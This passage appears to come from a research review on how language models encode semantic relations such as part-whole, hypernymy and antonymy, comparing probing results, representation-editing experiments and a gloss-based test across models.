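| Parts of birds | 44 | −2 to 8 |

Even the category directions may have little to do with parts. Wheel minus car and engine minus lorry both subtract a vehicle, so their average will largely mean "not a vehicle". Proietti and Lenci likewise suspect that the similarity of the wholes explains most of the agreement. The probe in the geometry study could still pick up such patterns, because its weights can combine a different pattern for each kind of thing.

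### Changing the model's own answers

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, went beyond probes and changed models' predictions by editing their internal representations. They used hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and for each parent they calculated a direction in the model's representation space, such as one for "part of France". In the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the France direction from the representation of "Paris" and added the Germany direction. They counted the edit as a success if the model then assigned "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

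In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time, and switching them changed the prediction as intended 56% of the time. Random directions of the same size did so about 0.1% of the time. This is much better evidence that the model uses these directions than a change in a probe's label would be. The places are also connected by a kind of part-whole relation, and for that relation the switch succeeded 65% of the time on a shared set of examples.

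The results for Qwen3 14B show why both measurements are necessary. For organisms, Sakata and colleagues could read out the correct parent 80% of the time, but switching directions worked only 12% of the time. They had kept only examples that the models answered correctly, so Qwen had access to the relation. It presumably relied mostly on a different encoding from the one they found.

### Comparing the internal evidence with the answers

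At first sight, the internal evidence contradicts the gloss test. Part-whole relations have some of the clearest structure in the geometry study, yet models answer holonymy questions badly. Antonymy has weak structure there but is the relation they name best. Part of the contradiction comes from comparing different measures. The gloss test requires correct answers in both orders, and Cao and colleagues report the same thing for their probe. Without the subtraction for random numbers, the percentages are:

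| Relation | Probe on Llama 3.1 8B, both orders right | Average of 17 models on the gloss test, both orders right |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 25 | 22 |
| Holonymy | 7 | 3 |
| Antonymy | 5 | 50 |

The close match for hypernymy is partly luck, since the models, inputs and number of labels all differ. But by this measure, holonymy is weak both in the models' internal states and in their answers. The probe can often detect a part-whole relation but not identify which word is the part.

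Diera and Scherp could read antonymy out of Llama 3.1 8B with 98% accuracy, while Cao and colleagues scored only 0.15 with the same model, so the difference must come from their methods. The most likely reason is that Diera and Scherp put both words in one sentence. A model that processes "happy" and "sad" together can compare them, and its internal states may then encode the result. They may also encode that "sad" is likely to appear near "happy". Neither is possible when the words come from separate sentences. The gloss test also allows the comparison, because both definitions are in the prompt.

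The data probably matter as well. Cao and colleagues had only 137 pairs of opposite senses, all nouns, compared with more than 3,500 pairs for hypernymy. Diera and Scherp had 1,000 pairs of opposites, including adjectives and verbs. Their filters did not exclude opposites that differ only by a prefix, such as "happy" and "unhappy", and WordNet has many of these. A probe could learn to recognise the prefix even if all the test words were new. This might also explain why fastText, which builds a word's vector from pieces of its spelling, did as well as Llama on antonymy.

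For holonymy, models may still encode some knowledge that their answers don't show. GPT-5.6 Luna almost never answered "holonym", much as Qwen3-0.6B never answered "no" to the logic questions. Villuri and colleagues found that four worked examples fixed most of Qwen3-0.6B's problem by shifting the point at which it switched answers, while its ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same. In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, five worked examples significantly improved holonymy scores for seven of the 17 models. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0.02 to 0.17, but Luna stayed at 0.01.

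The gloss test used only each model's top answer, so it can't distinguish a model that gave "holonym" a probability just below its top answer from one that gave it almost none. Comparing the probability of "holonym" across all the pairs would distinguish them. If it were consistently higher for real part-whole pairs, the model would have the information and a simple correction could recover it. If it were no higher, but a probe could still identify those pairs from the model's internal states, the model would have the information but not use it in its answer.
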